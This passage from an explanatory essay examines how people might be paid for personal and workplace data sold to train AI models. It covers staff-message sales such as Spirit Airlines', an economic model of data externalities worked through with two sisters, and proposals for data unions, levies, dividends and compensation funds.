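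Kled deals with bystanders differently. The company says its software removes their faces, along with addresses and number plates, before a buyer receives the file. It also logs every deletion, but deleting a file from a marketplace doesn't affect a model that a buyer has already trained on it. European law lets people withdraw their consent at any time, though this doesn't make the earlier use unlawful. Someone who sells a recording and regrets it is therefore in much the same position as Ines, except that the seller received a few dollars.

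### What employers earn from their staff's data

The larger sums go to companies that sell what their employees wrote. IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI* (2026) reports that this material sells for six-figure sums, often without the workers' knowledge. Buyers want it to train AI agents, which need examples of how people get work done. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. An agent can learn from the combined records of the support ticket, the engineers' chat about the cause, the email with the solution, and the archived code that fixed the problem.

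Startups that are closing down now regularly sell their internal data. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* quotes a Forbes report on cielo24, a captioning company that sold 13 years of chats, tickets and emails. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, arranged the sale. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that SimpleClosure handled nearly 100 such deals in a year and recovered over $1 million for founders. That averages about $10,000 per deal, though Gizmodo put the top prices in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

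| What was for sale | Price | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| A user's phone calls, through Neon | 15 to 30 cents a minute | The user |
| A failed crypto startup's chats and documents | About $15,000 | The founder |
| The startup Warmly's chats, files and meeting transcripts | Up to $300,000, refused | Nobody |
| Spirit Airlines' emails, messages and staff records | $10 million | The bankrupt airline's estate |

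The crypto startup's founder also got about $25,000 for its code, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's article. Warmly turned down its offer from the data company Mercor and several similar approaches later. But the market is growing quickly. 财联社 reports that Protege, which helps companies sell internal data, has handled at least $100 million in deals this year, up from about $30 million in the same period last year.

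These prices are poor evidence of what the data is worth. According to the magazine, no company has published tests of whether real office records train agents better than the alternatives do. A buyer at the data company Surge AI said that one firm's chat history could be worth more than another's chats, emails and calendars combined. Buyers seem to be paying because they hope the data will be useful and because their rivals are bidding.

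Spirit's workers had little to do with the sale of their data. Google outbid Mercor in August 2026 for 100 million emails, 500 million Teams messages and 176,000 employee records. The price came to less than 2 cents per message. Divided among the people in the employee records, it would have been about $57 each, but the seller was the airline. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly*, point out that the sale agreement covered customers' privacy and didn't mention employees'. Both are lawyers at EPIC, an American privacy group that supported the flight attendants' union in court.

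The seller also can't always speak for everyone in the records. Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* describes an approach to a journalist, whose notes would naturally include what other people had said. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX has discussed buying defunct startups' customer records to train Grok. Constantin adds that in Europe, a failed company can't sell data it never had the right to sell.

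### Who shares the revenue?

Large content owners have been selling to AI companies for longer, and they rarely pass the money on. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 publicly disclosed deals. Only six mention sharing revenue with the people who produced the data, and the amount is public for only one of those, at $2,500. The deals with known prices total $677.3 million. Reddit alone had licensed $203 million of data by early 2024 and paid nothing to the people who wrote the posts.

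Comparing $2,500 with $677.3 million is a little unfair, because 57 of the 73 deals don't disclose a price and the $2,500 may not be a total. HarperCollins offered its authors that amount per book in 2024 for AI training. Most of the deals also concern news, images and academic work, where copyright gives the seller something definite to license. Only 14 involve posts and other material from ordinary users. Still, 67 deals show no sign of revenue sharing, and people like Ines are in the weakest position.

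Jia and colleagues blame lost records of who made what, weak bargaining power, and one-off payments that don't reflect the data's later value. OpenAI, Google or Perplexity was the buyer in more than 40% of the deals. Only three deals involved recurring payments. A platform that has sold its users' posts for a lump sum has no financial reason to keep track of whose posts they were.

### Why one person's price falls towards zero

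Even with perfect records and honest sellers, a market might pay people almost nothing for data they care about a lot. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2022) makes this argument with an economic model in which a platform buys data from people whose characteristics are related. One person's data reveals something about the others, so each sale makes everyone else's privacy less worth protecting. Economists call this effect on people outside the sale an externality.

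Suppose a company wants to know about the health of Ines and her sister Clara, and each would lose $100 worth of privacy if it learned everything about her. They share genes and a family history, so suppose also that each sister's data reveals 90% of what the company wants to know about the other. (Real sisters' health is much less alike.) If Clara sells, Ines has already lost $90 and would lose only another $10 by selling, so she will accept anything above $10. Clara reasons the same way about Ines. The company can therefore buy both sisters' data for about $20, although together they lose $200.

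If each of the two people values her privacy at v, and the other's data reveals a share r of her information, each gets v(1 − r) but loses privacy worth v.

| Share revealed by the other sister (r) | Price each | Paid to both | Lost by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $200 | $200 |
| 50% | $50 | $100 | $200 |
| 90% | $10 | $20 | $200 |
| 99% | $1 | $2 | $200 |

The trade can go ahead even when it does more harm than good. If full knowledge of each sister is worth $60 to the company, the company gains $120 and the sisters lose $200.

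If the sisters agree that neither will sell, an offer of $10 fails. But the company can then offer Clara $101. If she accepts, it gets $60 worth of information about her and $54 worth about Ines. It then has no reason to buy from Ines, since her data would add only $6 of value and she would want $10 for it. Ines loses $90 and gets nothing, even though she never agreed to sell. She is about as badly off as when both sisters sold.

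The same effect occurs with millions of people instead of two sisters, and each person's contribution to a large model is also almost zero. The company has little reason to offer much, and people have little left to protect by refusing.

However, the argument doesn't apply to all data. A phone number or a password reveals nothing about anyone else's, so r is close to zero and the seller can hold out for payment that covers the full loss. The argument also fails when data is revealing only in combination. If Clara's data says nothing about Ines until the company adds Ines's own, Ines still stands to lose the full $100 by selling. And some people object to the company using their words at all, whatever it could learn elsewhere, so Clara's sale doesn't reduce the payment they would need for that.

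The theory explains some of the risks to Ines better than others. A model could learn that this named nurse in Porto has epilepsy only from her own post and perhaps a colleague's. But what it could infer about her from her shopping or writing style comes almost entirely from other people's data, so her refusal would hardly protect her.

A sale can create value even when the price is near zero. If the sisters had valued their privacy at $30 each and the company had valued the knowledge at $60, the sale would have created value, though the company would have kept nearly all of it. As a remedy, Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary alter the data before sale so that it reveals nothing about people who haven't sold theirs. Removing bystanders' faces is a crude version of this. Doing it for text would be much harder, since a post about a hospital ward is partly about everyone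 who works there.

The model is theoretical and assumes that people know how much others' data sales reveal about them, which hardly anyone does. In practice, people may demand more than the model predicts, as in the Facebook experiment, or accept very little, such as a pizza in exchange for their friends' addresses.

### Four collective answers

If separate sales expose everyone, people could act together. Proposals for doing this fall roughly into four groups, though some combine them.

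| Scheme | Who pays | Who qualifies | How shares are set | What people need to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data as labour | The company using the data | People who produce it | By time, quality or usefulness | The pay and the terms |
| Data union | The company wanting access | Members | By the union's rules | Whether the union is competent and honest |
| Levy | AI developers, from their revenue | Whoever the law names | By law or by a collecting body | How to claim, if they have to |
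| Dividend | A public fund | Usually all residents | Equally | Almost nothing |

In 2018, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff, Jiménez-Hernández, Lanier and Weyl proposed treating data as labour, rather than taking the usual view of it as a by-product that companies collect for free. They wanted companies to pay people for producing data and to help them produce better data. The workers who film chores in India come close to this arrangement, although nobody set it up as a trial of the idea. A wage suits someone who makes data on purpose, but it suits Ines badly because she wrote her post for other patients. Paying her for the typing would bring in 16 cents at the replacement cost worked out earlier, and a colleague whose illness somebody else wrote about would receive no wage.

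### Data unions and their bargaining power

Lanier and Weyl added a bargaining body in the same year, called a mediator of individual data. It would negotiate for its members, as a trade union does, and could withhold their data if a company offered too little. The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since 2023, recognises data cooperatives that can do some of this. Jia and colleagues suggest temporary unions that form around a task. For example, a developer who wanted a better epilepsy chatbot would train small test models on samples from many sources, estimate which combination helped most, and bargain with those contributors as a group.

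A union only has power if the company can't do without its members. In the invented formula used earlier, losing all the data would raise the model's error by 4 points, but losing the data of half of the 10 million contributors would raise it by only about 0.0005. A union of half the contributors would therefore have almost no power, though a union of everyone would have a great deal. A narrow group with scarce data, such as people with a rare disease, has better prospects, provided that nearly all of them join. As with the sisters, the company needs data from only one member of the group if that person's data resembles the rest.

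Jia and colleagues' version also needs a record that tracks each piece of data through training and lists every contributor, including small ones. This record would make payment possible, but for data from a patients' forum, it would also be a list of patients.

*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes a way round this that lets people keep their data. A buyer sends a calculation and a budget to each person's device, which accepts or refuses according to its owner's rules. Ines could require, for example, that at least a hundred others take part. Her device then splits its answer into three random-looking numbers that add up to the real one, and sends each to a different computer. The buyer gets only the group's total. The researchers tested this on health statistics from 1,000 participants. It would work well for a question like how many patients have side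 effects from a drug, though the totals would still reveal things about patients who refused. Training a language model would take far more computation, because the model has to learn from whole texts.

The flight attendants' dispute with Google is probably the best recent test of collective bargaining over AI training data. Hong (2026), in *'Adding insult to injury'*, reported the union's objection to the Spirit data sale in August. Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* described the legal questions as novel and the dispute as an early chance for unions to influence standards on employee privacy. A federal judge approved the sale in November, but Google had already agreed with the union to anonymise the workers' data, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*.

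So the union won better privacy but no money for the messages. That may well have been the right thing to ask for, since the sale price came to at most $57 each. But the union already existed, had lawyers, and could object in bankruptcy court before Google got the data. People whose posts companies scraped from the open web have none of these advantages, and most American workers have no union either. Mary Fosse, who sponsored a Washington state bill called the Worker Data Privacy Act, complained that employers could treat workers' messages "essentially like scrap metal". Her bill would protect workers without a union by barring employers from selling such records, even anonymised ones, rather than by setting a price.

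### Levies and dividends

A levy avoids bargaining. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models could go to the government for redistribution. He was thinking of people who lose their jobs to AI, but the same mechanism could compensate people whose data trained it. In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed that AI developers who train on copyrighted work pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to creators. Creators can register their works with such a body, but there is no similar register for personal data, and few people would want one.

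A levy could fund a dividend. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, called for a data dividend in 2019, but no law followed. Andrew Yang's Data Dividend Project tried to organise users instead. In 2023, Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier proposed an AI dividend, in which large companies would pay a small fee on what their models generate and the government would share the money equally among all residents. The usual precedent is Alaska, which invests part of its oil income and paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. No government seems to have paid a dividend from AI or personal data so far.

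Equal shares suit personal data because nobody has to work out whose post is in which model. They also pay people exposed by other people's data sales, whom a market leaves out. But residence is only a rough guide to whose data was used. An American dividend would pay a newborn in Ohio and give Ines nothing, even if an American company had trained on her post.

A company would also owe the same levy on its revenue whether it trained on medical forums or avoided them, so a levy should supplement rules about sensitive data and can't replace them. Under a levy, people would get more when the company sells more, which the states objected to in Clearview's equity-linked settlement.

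### Two dollars each, or a common fund?

Suppose an AI company has revenue of $20 billion a year and pays a levy of 1%, or $200 million. Shared among 100 million people, that is $2 each. At Amodei's 3%, it would be $6. The levy would have to be 10% of revenue to reach the $20 used earlier, and five times the company's revenue to match Alaska's dividend.

The cost of distributing the money could use up much of this. Finding and paying 100 million people would cost $500 million at the $5 per person assumed earlier. A tax credit would be far cheaper, because the tax office already knows who people are, but it would miss those who don't file a return. If people had to apply and only one in ten did, each would get $20, and the money would go to those who had heard of the scheme.

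A common fund could do more with the same $200 million. In the invented case above, 1,000 out of 10 million people could prove losses averaging $20,000. At that rate, 100 million people would include 10,000 with such losses, and compensating them in full would cost $200 million. The same money could therefore either give everyone $2 or fully compensate the people the model has harmed. Most people would probably prefer the second option if they considered it before knowing whether they would be harmed, since it works like insurance.

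One good objection to a fund is that a company that can be shown to have caused harm should pay for it directly, and a fund might let it avoid paying. The fund could address this by paying the person first and then recovering the money from the company. That would help Ines a great deal, because she may be able to show that her employer learned about her epilepsy from a chatbot but not be able to prove that the developer broke the law.

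The more serious objection is that somebody else decides how to spend the money. In the Google location settlement, for example, none of the money went to the people Google had tracked. A government could also spend the levy on something unrelated, as often happens with special taxes. In September 2025, Senator Mark Kelly proposed an AI Horizon Fund, which AI companies would fund, to pay for things like training workers and upgrading energy infrastructure. These may be good uses, but they don't compensate someone whose medical history is in a model.

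Direct payments are harder to divert, and people notice if they stop, which is part of the reason Alaska's dividend has lasted since 1982. But while a $1,000 payment is worth defending, few people would notice if $2 failed to arrive. For sums this small, a fund is better if the law limits it to compensating people and to work they can't do themselves, such as testing models for memorised records. People whose data is at stake should elect some of the board, and payments should depend on harm, so that Ines could apply from Porto.
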